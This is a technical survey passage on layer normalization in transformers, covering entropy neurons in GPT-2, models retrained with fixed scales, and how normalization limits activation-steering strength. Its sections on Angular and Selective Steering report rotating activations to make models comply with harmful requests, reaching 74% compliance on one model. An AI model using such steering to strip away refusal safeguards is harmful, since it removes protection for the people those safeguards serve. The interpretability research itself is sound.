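The neurons also respond to context. When a 100-token passage appears twice in a row, GPT-2 small predicts the second copy with high confidence, and the activations of several entropy neurons change. Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of the strongest, neuron 11.2378, at its average from the first copy, which reduced the output's entropy during the second copy by up to 70%. Disabling the induction heads, which detect the repetition, brought the neuron's activation most of the way back to its level in the first copy. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the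 model is right and prevents loss spikes when the model is confidently wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on the link with induction heads by examining whether entropy neurons help control copying from the prompt.

This is the best evidence that training can preserve a mechanism for its effect on a normalization scale, since the mechanism has little other use. The very large coordinates described earlier similarly affect the other coordinates through normalizations inside the network, and freezing the scale would hide that effect too.

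### GPT-2 models with fixed scales

Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 models to divide by constants, to test whether a model can do without varying scales. They switched the normalizations to constants in stages, starting with those before the MLPs, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra term in the training objective discouraged the final scale from varying across token positions. For comparison, they gave a second copy of each model the same amount of further training with its normalization intact.

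The table shows the average loss on The Pile, excluding sequences with characters that were missing from the further training data.

| Model | Original | Further training, LayerNorm kept | Further training, fixed scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The modified GPT-2 XL has a loss 0.025 higher than the original, so it gives the actual next token about 2.5% less probability on a geometric average. Part of that increase comes from the further training itself, since the comparison model also got slightly worse on this data.

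The average gap between frozen and recomputed effects for attention heads was 49% in the original GPT-2 small and zero with fixed scales. It was 58% in the copy that was trained further but kept LayerNorm, so further training alone did not close the gap. The term "direct effect" can mislead here. Baroni and colleagues use it for the recomputed figure because that figure bypasses later heads and MLPs, while Stolfo and colleagues use it for the frozen figure because that one bypasses the scale.

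The 49% gap for heads seems to conflict with the finding that the scale makes no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the metrics. As the ablation examples showed, rescaling distorts a single logit more than a difference between logits, and the loss depends only on differences. A head's output is also usually a larger share of the stream than a single neuron's.

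Removing the varying scales disabled the entropy neurons, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three with their averages lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The same ablation changed neither in the fixed-scale model. Even before the scales were fixed, ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL moved its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

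The fixed-scale models were also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing three neurons does not explain all of the change. In the GPT-2 small copy that kept LayerNorm, ablating the top three neurons made its entropy match the fixed-scale model's, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

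The same neurons kept their long output vectors and tiny effect on the logits in the fixed-scale models, even though they no longer did anything there. This weakens any argument that infers the neurons' function from weights alone. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that base models and their chat-tuned versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar ratios of weight norm to logit effect, and concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two differ in confidence. But the comparison uses weights, so the neurons could still fire differently.

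### Why removal does not show that GPT-2 ignored its scales

In their preprint, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that a GPT-2 model can learn to work with fixed scales, but the original model had not learned this, which is why it stopped working when all its normalizations were removed at once.

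The models changed substantially as they adapted. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the residual stream at the first token grows from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer, far above the length at other positions. In the fixed-scale version, the first-token length stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Lengths had varied widely under LayerNorm but became nearly uniform, partly because of the added training objective, though this also happened in runs without it.

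Average loss is also an insensitive measure of what the scales do. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium affect entropy about thirty times as much as loss, in relative terms, so a model without them could have almost the same loss. Longer training did not close the remaining gap in loss, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that LayerNorm gives a small but persistent benefit.

The difference was much larger on rare inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, the fixed-scale GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 text samples caused nearly all of the gap in average loss. They contained characters or combinations that the further training had not included, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. Recomputing the scale limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, and therefore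 the logits, however long the stream becomes, but dividing by a fixed scale does not.

### Fidelity against the component's message

The first argument for recomputing is that, as noted above, a frozen run measures a computation the model never performs. The resulting error is severe for entropy neurons. Ranking last-layer neurons by their frozen contributions to the logits would put the strongest regulators of confidence near the bottom. Freezing also does not fully remove the component's influence on the scale from the measurement, because the component helped set the clean scale that the frozen run uses.

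Supporters of freezing can accept all this and still object that the recomputed effect combines the effect of a component's specific content with the effect of its change to the scale. The scale is a single number that multiplies everything in the stream, so it cannot carry a name, a place or any other specific content. Any other vector with the same length and the same angle to the rest of the stream would change it by the same amount. If ablating a head that copies names also amplifies an unrelated signal about punctuation, that amplification is not evidence of what the head communicates. Its size also depends on the ablation method, which is part of the experiment rather than the model.

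Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give an example of how much the replacement can matter, though they did not examine the scales. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where the next token is a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head an input with a different number left it at 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps to recognize that the token is a number, and that only the noise disrupts this.

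This supports the worry about side effects but doesn't necessarily justify freezing the scale. A more natural replacement also keeps the scale close to its clean value, without forcing any later layer to use a divisor that doesn't match its input. Freezing has a clearer advantage when the experimenter needs to know which direction carries a piece of information. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) considers removing from an activation the direction that most affects a token's logit. If that direction comes from the exact gradient through RMSNorm, it is orthogonal to the activation, so removing it changes nothing. Leaving the normalization out of the calculation gives a direction that the activation can have a component along.

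The disagreement is about whether the model uses the change in length that a component causes. It does for entropy neurons, at least in the smaller models that Stolfo and colleagues tested. Their weights stay large despite a penalty that should have shrunk them, their activation follows the context, and their effect on confidence mostly disappears when the scale is frozen. The evidence is much thinner for ordinary attention heads. The 49% gap shows that the scale carries a large part of a head's measured effect on a single logit, but the gap would be the same if the change in scale were only a side effect of deleting the head. Settling this would take evidence like that for the neurons, such as a head whose effect on the stream's length changes with context in a way that improves the model's predictions.

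## How layer normalization limits the effect of steering strength

A steering vector can be many times longer than the residual stream activation it is added to, but layer normalization limits its effect by rescaling the sum to a fixed length before each sublayer.

Suppose the stream at one token has length $N$, and the experimenter adds a unit vector at right angles to it, multiplied by a strength $a$. The new length is $\sqrt{N^2+a^2}$. As fractions of the normalized vector's length, the steered direction and the original content have shares of

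$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{N^2+a^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{N}{\sqrt{N^2+a^2}}.$$

The squares of the two shares add up to 1. If the experimenter freezes the scale, the divisor stays at $N$ and the shares are $a/N$ and 1. For a stream of length 100:

| Strength | Steered direction, recomputed | Original content, recomputed | Steered direction, frozen | Original content, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
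| 20 | 0.196 | 0.981 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.970 | 0.243 | 4 | 1 |

At a strength of 20, recomputing the scale and freezing it give nearly the same result. With the scale recomputed, each further unit of strength has less effect as strength grows. The first unit adds 0.01 to the steered share, a unit at strength 100 adds 0.0035, and a unit at 400 adds 0.00014. With the scale frozen, every unit adds 0.01.

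Past a strength of 100, stronger steering mostly shrinks the original activation's share. Going from 100 to 400 raises the steered share by 0.26 and lowers the original share by 0.46. This loss is the rescaling term of the two-term identity, so a frozen run leaves it out. At the final normalization, the same loss flattens the model's predictions, even among words unrelated to the concept. If two tokens are 3 logits apart and the steering vector favors neither, the odds between them are about 20 to 1 without steering, 8 to 1 at a strength of 100 and 2 to 1 at 400.

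Most steering vectors are not exactly perpendicular to the stream. If the cosine between the steering vector and the stream is $c$, and $r = a/N$, the steered share becomes $(c+r)/\sqrt{1+2cr+r^2}$. At a strength of 50 on a stream of length 100, the share is 0.76 when the cosine is +0.5. When the cosine is −0.5, the share is zero because the steering vector exactly cancels the stream's component in the opposite direction. In both cases the share still approaches 1 as the strength grows.

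### One coefficient at different tokens

Apart from the cosine, the share depends only on the ratio of the strength to the stream's length at that token, so the same strength gives different shares at different tokens. A strength of 20 gives a share of 0.196 where the stream has length 100 and 0.371 where it has length 50.

The share can vary widely between layers. In GPT-2 Medium, an early layer lengthens the first token's vector about sevenfold, so a perpendicular steering vector of length 500 would have a share of 0.71 at that token before the layer and 0.14 after it.

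*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measures how much these lengths vary by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token has its own distribution of lengths, and the variation levels off after the first few tokens. The variation is much higher when all the prompt's tokens are pooled, because typical length differs by position. Among the tokens the model generates, the variation is more stable in most instruction-tuned models. A single coefficient is therefore easier to justify for steering during generation than for steering every position of a prompt.

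### The limit at very large strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens to a transformer's output as the strength $\alpha$ grows without bound. They add the vector $v$ at some layer, at every token position, and let the model recompute its normalizations.

1. The skip connections carry $\alpha v$ to the end of the model unchanged. The final stream is $h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$, where $h$ is the stream at the steered layer and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later attention layers and MLPs write in the steered run.
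2. Every one of those sublayers receives a normalized input, and the size of that input has a maximum that does not depend on $\alpha$. An attention head writes a linear map of a weighted average of such inputs, and an MLP applies a continuous function to one, so the size of each write has a maximum too. The model has finitely many layers, so $R(\alpha)$ stays below some constant however large $\alpha$ becomes.
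3. The final normalization ignores the length of its input, so it gives the same result for $v + (h + R(\alpha))/\alpha$ as for the stream itself when $\alpha$ is positive. The second term shrinks to zero, and the normalized vector tends to $\mathrm{LN}(v)$. For large negative strengths it tends to $\mathrm{LN}(-v)$.

The logits therefore tend to the unembedding of the normalized steering vector. In this limit, the prompt no longer affects them, and every steered position gives the same prediction. This requires $v$ to be nonzero and, with LayerNorm, to remain nonzero after centering.

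The bound also gives a rough estimate of how quickly the final stream approaches its limiting direction. If the length of $h + R(\alpha)$ never exceeds 300, then at a strength of 3,000 the final stream lies within 6 degrees of a unit steering vector.

With all the scales frozen, the second step fails. The sublayers would receive inputs that grow with $\alpha$, their outputs would be unbounded, and the logits could grow indefinitely. The argument carries over to Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, because normalizing a sublayer's output also limits the size of what it adds to the stream. In the original post-norm transformer, the next normalization instead shrinks the steered stream itself, so later layers can still add outputs comparable in size to it.

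### What a model without normalization predicts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive their other results in a much simpler model that has no normalization at all. Each context has its own freely trained vector, and the logits are a matrix times that vector. They assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. Steering then changes the probability of a next token $z$ after a context $c$ to

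$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) \propto p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)},$$

where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept minus its average log-probability after texts that do not.

An example with three tokens shows the consequence. Let their probabilities be 90%, 9% and 1%, and let $M$ be −1, 1 and 2.

| Strength | Token with M = −1 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 2 |
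|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% |

The middle token's probability rises and then falls. In general, a token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average of $M$ under the steered distribution, and steering keeps raising that average. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ gain probability throughout, and those with the lowest lose it throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases.

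The simplified model also predicts how steering affects cross-entropy, the average loss on ordinary text. Near zero strength the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\,\alpha^2,$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts. There is no term in $\alpha$ itself because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of the loss, so a small step in either direction costs almost nothing at first and then more.

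None of these results depends on normalization, but the simplified model is inaccurate at large strengths. Its logits keep growing in proportion to $\alpha$, so the leading token's probability approaches 1 and the loss rises without limit, roughly linearly. In a real transformer, normalization makes the predictions settle at a fixed distribution, which may spread over several tokens, and makes the loss level off.

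Normalization alone can also make a token's logit rise and then fall as steering strength increases. For example, the logit might be 3 when the normalized vector points entirely along either the original stream or the steering vector. When the two have equal shares of 0.707, the logit peaks at 4.24, and it falls back toward 3 as the strength increases further. In real models, a probability that rises and falls may therefore result from competition between tokens, normalization, or both.

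### Tests on eleven models and a rule for choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and math. They made each vector from 500 generated texts that showed the concept and 500 others, which in most experiments the model itself generated from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every position of the prompt, usually at a middle layer.

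Of the eight next tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200, most rose in probability to a peak and then fell as the steering strength increased, while a few kept rising. The leading tokens usually suited the concept, such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math or "cardiovascular" for medicine. This fits the limit of large strength, in which the steering vector alone determines the prediction. The match was poorer for steering at early layers.

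To measure how often the concept appeared in whole texts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge them. The curves were mostly S-shaped, though some rose early and dipped before rising again. For the concept "evil" in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of this rise.

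Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength, rose in both directions, and leveled off at large strengths. This plateau is the clearest sign of normalization in these experiments, because the simplified model predicts that the loss keeps rising.

They therefore suggest choosing a strength in two steps. The experimenter first finds the largest strength at which the model has not clearly degenerated, meaning its probability has not collapsed onto a few tokens and its output still depends on the prompt. Up to that strength, the experimenter picks the one that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

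The rule narrows the search for a steering strength, but a search is still needed. Normalization explains why an upper bound exists, but the bound's value depends on the length of the stream, its angle to the vector and how well the later layers work on the steered stream. The best strength also varies between prompts, because the peaks in the simplified model depend on the context's original probabilities and, in a real model, the stream's length varies too.

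### Coherent text at a coefficient of 2,000

Some 2023 steering experiments on GPT-2 XL seem to contradict the limit. The researchers recorded the residual stream for the words "Anger" and "Calm" just before layer 20 of 48, and added the difference to the first few positions of a prompt. The difference was about the same length as the stream vectors it was added to. Multiplying it by 10 made the completions angrier, and multiplying it by 2,000 still gave fluent sentences on a prompt about a dead dog and a refused raise.

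The explanation is that the steering changed only the first few positions, while the model predicts each new word from the last position. At the steered positions, almost nothing remained except the steering vector, as expected in the limit of large coefficients. But attention heads at other positions read only a normalized copy of the steered positions, so a vector 2,000 times too long reaches them at ordinary size. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and equally long, the copy lies 5.7 degrees from the steering direction at a coefficient of 10 and 0.03 degrees at 2,000, so the later positions receive nearly the same input in both cases.

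A follow-up measurement on the same model supports this account. Decoding the stream into a prediction at each layer showed that the predictions at the steered positions reached their final form at layer 20. The outputs of later layers stayed at their usual size, which was tiny compared with the enlarged stream.

The activations at unsteered positions therefore approach their own limit as the coefficient grows, and this limit still depends on the rest of the prompt. The model loses the information in the overwritten tokens, except what the first 20 layers had already copied to other positions.

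Another vector, made from two sentences about talking constantly about weddings, ruined the text at a coefficient of 100, and the researchers did not know why. A plausible reason is that the vector covered too many positions. The longer sentence has seven words and the prompt had eight, so the vector overwrote most of the prompt and left the last position little other information to use. A much weaker wedding vector left the text coherent when added at the front or middle of the prompt but not at the end, which is consistent with this explanation.

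Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every position. The same nominal strength can be harmless in one setup and destructive in another, depending on which positions are steered, so a report of steering strength needs to state those positions.

### Inserting the vector after a normalization

An experimenter can also add the vector after a normalization, directly to a sublayer's input. That input then becomes $x/S + b\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $b$ is its strength. The steered part grows in proportion to $b$ without limit, because the input is not normalized again before the sublayer. Apart from the learned gain, the sublayer receives the same input as if the experimenter had added $bS\,u$ to the stream and frozen the scale at $S$. The effect on later layers differs, because the vector never joins the stream and reaches them only through the sublayer's output.

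Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a case in which this choice mattered a great deal. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics, and trained a single steering vector at one layer's output by reinforcement learning, leaving all the model's weights alone. They repeated this for every layer and scored the results on six sets of math problems. The unsteered model averaged 14.3% and full fine-tuning reached 43.8%. Most layers gave between 35% and 40%, but two did much worse:

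| Layer that received the vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5% |
| 23 | 20.9% |
| 24 | 21.1% |
| 25 | 38.2% |

To find the cause, they trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization did about as well as one inserted at layer 25's output. They conclude that this normalization limits the effect of vectors inserted before it.

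The result shows where the problem occurs but not why. Each insertion point had its own newly trained vector, so the experiment did not compare the same vector before and after the normalization. The residual stream's large norm is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a vector added at layer 25's output worked well even though it had to pass through layer 26's input normalization, where the stream's norm is probably at least as large. Something particular to layer 25's normalization, such as its learned gains or a few very large coordinates, seems more likely.

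The gap was also smaller when the model always chose its most likely token instead of sampling, with 33.4% for layer 24 and 40.8% for layer 25. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable dip. The finding is a good reason to try both sides of a normalization when steering at one layer fails, but it doesn't establish that steering after one is generally better.

### Units for steering strength

Because the effect depends on the stream's length, the coefficient alone is a poor measure of an intervention's strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report coefficients in raw activation units, which can't be compared between models. The length of the added vector depends on both the coefficient and the length of the steering vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted strengths up to 200 for their ordinary vectors and up to 2,000 for vectors scaled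 to unit length.

Multiplying a unit vector by a number removes the dependence on the steering vector's original length, but the effect still depends on the length of the residual stream. The experimenter can remove that dependence too by stating the strength as a fraction of the stream's length, using either the typical length at that layer or the length at each token. The table compares these conventions for two tokens, assuming a steering vector perpendicular to the stream and a typical stream length of 75 at the layer. Each cell gives the share of the steered direction after normalization.

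| Strength stated as | Token with stream length 100 | Token with stream length 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times a raw vector of length 40 | 0.196 | 0.371 |
| 0.5 times a raw vector of length 80 | 0.371 | 0.625 |
| 20 times a unit vector | 0.196 | 0.371 |
| 0.2 of the layer's typical length | 0.148 | 0.287 |
| 0.2 of the token's own length | 0.196 | 0.196 |

Only the last convention gives both tokens the same share. It also gives them the same scale ratio at the next normalization, so the original content shrinks by the same factor everywhere. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use it to steer three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but still tune the strength for each concept. For personality traits and emotions, they report the strongest effect that keeps both fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85%, a criterion close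 to the two-step rule.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) rescales the vectors for different behaviors to their average length within each layer, so that a given coefficient adds a vector of the same length for every behavior in that layer. It also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream, which allows comparison across layers and models.

Several experiments support measuring steering strength relative to the length of the residual stream. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that in Gemma 2 2B, large coefficients lower accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test more in early layers, where the stream is shorter, than in late ones. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that steering verb tense worked at strengths of 5 to 25 in Llama-8B, while Qwen-7B, whose stream is generally longer, needed much higher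 ones. The part of the stream that encoded the original tense also grew with depth, staying a roughly constant fraction of the total length, so the strength needed to override it grows in the same proportion.

The stream's full length can be a poor unit, though. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotion vectors, reports stream lengths of about 244 to 391 at the layers it steers. The vectors are differences between average activations and have lengths of 33 to 59. The full stream is about seven times as long as these vectors, and the paper argues that a vector of that size would produce degenerate text. Experimenters can easily report strength both in multiples of the natural difference, which shows how far the intervention goes beyond what real inputs do, and as a fraction of the stream's length, which shows how much of the next layer's input it takes up.

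A few very large coordinates make the second measure misleading. In the earlier example, where one coordinate is 100 and the others have a combined length of 30, steering at 0.2 of the total length adds a vector of length 20.9. If that vector is zero in the large coordinate, its share after normalization is about 0.2. The share rises to 0.57 once the learned gain has shrunk the large coordinate to near zero. Measuring the length after applying the gain would give a fairer figure.

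Adding a vector that is the same fraction of the stream's length can also have different effects at different depths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested one set of coefficients at several layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. At layer 24, close to the output, steering made the text incoherent. The paper attributes this to the stream's length, which was about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard. However, if the coefficients multiply the stream's length, as this explanation implies, the added vector was the same fraction of the stream at both layers, and the next normalization would have canceled the difference. A likelier reason is that very few layers remained after layer 24 to adapt to the change. The paper also observes that steering does more harm near the output.

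## Steering that controls direction and norm separately

Adding a scaled steering vector changes both the direction and the norm of the residual stream, by amounts that vary across tokens. Some methods therefore rotate the residual stream toward the steering direction instead. The experimenter chooses the angle directly and either keeps the original norm or sets it separately.

### Adding, rotating and rescaling

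Let the stream $h$ at one token have length $N$, let $s$ be the steering direction as a unit vector, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. The rest of the stream points along a unit vector $p$ perpendicular to $s$, so

$$h = N\left(c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;p\right).$$

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva call this cosine the concept score. If $q$ is the score the experimenter wants, three of the operations they compare are

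$$\text{add, then rescale:}\quad h' = N\,\frac{h+\alpha s}{\|h+\alpha s\|},$$

$$\text{rotate to a set angle:}\quad h' = N\left(q\,s+\sqrt{1-q^2}\;p\right),$$

$$\text{rotate, then multiply the norm by } b\text{:}\quad h' = bN\left(q\,s+\sqrt{1-q^2}\;p\right).$$

Suppose the stream has length 100 and is perpendicular to $s$. Adding a vector of length 75 along $s$ gives components of 75 along $s$ and 100 along $p$, so the length is 125 and the score is 0.6. Rescaling to the old length gives 60 and 80, and rotating to a score of 0.6 gives the same vector. Rotating to the same score with $b = 1.2$ gives 72 and 96. All of these vectors point the same way, so an RMSNorm layer gives the same output for each.

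Addition can reach any score $q$ below 1 if the coefficient varies by token:

$$\alpha = N\left(\frac{q\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-q^2}} - c\right).$$

The stream's length then changes by a factor of $\sqrt{1-c^2}/\sqrt{1-q^2}$. For a stream that starts perpendicular to $s$, the length increases by 5% at a score of 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7.

A rotation keeps the stream's length, so the next RMSNorm has the same scale as in the clean run, whether that scale is recomputed or frozen. The rotation still reduces the stream's other content, from 100 to 80 in the example. Plain addition leaves that content at 100, but the recomputed normalization then shrinks its share to 0.8, the same as after the rotation. Freezing the scale would prevent the reduction caused by an addition, but not the one caused by a rotation.

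### The case for keeping the norm

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that a steering coefficient is hard to tune because the norm of the residual stream varies between layers, while an angle has the same range in every layer. They also argue that direction matters more than norm because RMSNorm discards the norm.

The method works in a fixed plane. One axis is the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the other comes from how that direction varies across layers. It replaces the activation's component in this plane with one of the same length at a chosen angle and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. An adaptive version does this only when the activation points toward the harmful side.

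In six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, moving the target angle around the full circle took the models from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. Accuracy on general benchmarks mostly stayed close to that of the unsteered models. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, whose accuracy dropped between 160° and 280°.

Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after each normalization that precedes an attention layer or MLP. Adding a vector there would lengthen the sublayer's input, so there is more reason to preserve the norm than when steering the residual stream itself.

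However, their comparisons don't show that the benefit comes from keeping the norm. Rotation and carefully tuned addition in the same plane had identical success rates on all six models according to one classifier of harmful answers, and differed by at most two points according to another. The fixed plane made the text more stable than a plane containing the activation itself. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the worst perplexity at any angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the other. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. But both versions rotate and keep the norm, so the difference must come from the choice of plane.

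*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates the whole stream vector part of the way toward a direction associated with true answers. A gate increases the rotation for tokens that lean toward false answers and turns it off for those that already lean toward true ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers, the method raised the average multiple-choice score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 38.2% to 53.2%, while a standard additive method raised it to 40.5%. It raised a combined score for truthful and informative free-form answers from 48.2% to 54.6%, compared with 49.7% for the additive method.

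You and colleagues support the choice by measuring stream lengths. Across all 32 layers, the average lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1%. This is good evidence that length does not encode truthfulness in that model, but it doesn't show that changing the length is harmful.

The gate could also explain part of rotation's advantage, but not all of it, because rotation without the gate still gave multiple-choice accuracy 8 to 10 points higher than addition when both had reduced the variety of the activations by a similar amount. Keeping the norm did not prevent damage from strong steering. In a sweep on Llama 3.1 8B, raising the strength from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of truthful answers from 59% to 97% but cut the share of informative answers from 92% to 12%.

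*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates activations only at layers where harmful and harmless prompts have average projections of opposite sign on the steering direction. In tests on eight models, perplexity did not exceed the paper's threshold at any angle, and accuracy on general benchmarks stayed close to the unsteered level. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the method made the model comply with 74.0% of harmful requests, compared with 13.5% for Angular Steering and 39.4% for its adaptive version.

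Dang and Ngo attribute part of this to the norm because they mistakenly believe that the formula used in Angular Steering fails to preserve it. Their proof shows that the formula can change a vector even when the angle is set to zero, but not that it changes the vector's length. For example, if the component in the plane is $(3,4)$, setting its angle to zero gives $(5,0)$, which has the same length. The component outside the plane doesn't change, so by the Pythagorean theorem the whole vector keeps its length.

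The paper's ablation therefore tests something other than norm preservation. With the same layers and the same nominal angle, the paper's formula had success rates of 74.0%, 84.6% and 68.3% on three models, against 2.9%, 0% and 1.9% for the older one. But the paper's formula turns the activation *by* the angle, while the older formula turns it *to* the angle, and the angle used was the one that worked best with the paper's formula. The evidence for steering only selected layers is better, since rotating at every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the paper's formula lowered the success rate from 74.0% to 30.8%.

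Other comparisons of rotation and addition give mixed results. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found rotation more effective on harmful prompts than a matched additive update. *GGSS* (2026), which steers vision-language models to reduce bias, compared the two with the same gate. The difference was within sampling noise for models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, but rotation was significantly better on Pixtral 12B, where addition also lowered a capability score by 6.3 points. At full strength, adding and then rescaling to the original norm gave 72 unparseable responses out of 80, so something other than a change in norm must have caused them.

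### Matching the angle and varying the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the most direct test of whether the norm matters. They steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, by changing the stream at every token position at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. Of the four datasets, one covered truthfulness, one toxicity and two sentiment. For each model and dataset, all methods used the same steering direction, which was the difference between the average activations on the positive and negative examples in 256 pairs.

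To find out where a model encodes a concept, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, on three inputs: the raw stream vector, the vector scaled to unit length, and the length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, probes on raw and unit vectors differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. For truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 81.6% on raw vectors and 81.1% on unit vectors. Probes on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives about 50%.

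The result also held for Gemma 2 9B, although its stream lengths vary much more. At the steered layer, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. These concepts therefore depend mostly on direction, but the probes don't measure how a change in length affects later layers.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of bringing every token to the same score, rotating the residual stream and adding a vector to it. Both give the stream the same direction at each token, while only rotation keeps its original norm and addition lets it grow. Task results were similar on average, but at high scores rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

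They then rotated the activation to a set score and multiplied its norm by $b$. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text relative to the unsteered model and the change in task score in percentage points.

| Target score | Perplexity ratio, $b=1.0$ | Perplexity ratio, $b=1.2$ | Task change, $b=1.0$ | Task change, $b=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
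| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target score of 0.7, raising $b$ from 1.0 to 1.2 improved perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Task scores varied by at most 2.5 points across the tested range of $b$, from 0.9 to 1.2. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability.

The practical benefit is smaller than the factor of 1.8 suggests. A perplexity ratio of 83.5 means the model gives the actual next token roughly 1/84 of its usual probability, so the text is badly degraded at either length. Rotating to 0.3 gave a larger task gain than rotating to 0.7, with a small fraction of the perplexity increase, and the length made almost no difference at 0.3.

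Another of their comparisons seems to support the opposite conclusion. They calibrated plain addition and addition followed by rescaling to the old length, each with one coefficient for all tokens, to reach the target score on average. The two methods had very similar task scores and perplexity, although for the same coefficient the activations they produce also differ only in length.

The paper does not reconcile this with the strong effect of length in the other comparisons. The results may differ because steering with a single coefficient barely turns a very long vector, such as the first token's in Llama and Qwen models, while rotation to a set score turns it as far as any other. Length might then matter mainly at tokens whose direction a single coefficient barely changes. Exempting the first token from steering would be an easy way to check.

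Preserving the norm does not guarantee stability. Rotating every token by the same angle preserves the norm, as does adding a steering vector and rescaling the result, but at high scores the rotation gave much higher perplexity. The spread of angles across tokens matters as well as their average.

### Two explanations for the effect of length

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that the length of the residual stream vector determines how much information a token can represent. Strong steering at a fixed length uses much of the vector for the concept and leaves less room for the other information the model needs to write fluent text. Lengthening the vector would restore some of that room.

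Normalization makes this hard to accept literally. Scaling the stream by $b$ without changing its direction leaves the next sublayer's normalized input unchanged. Its only effect is that each later write counts for $1/b$ as much relative to the stream, or 83% when $b = 1.2$. This explanation is inferred from the architecture, and Aparin and Gaintseva did not test it.

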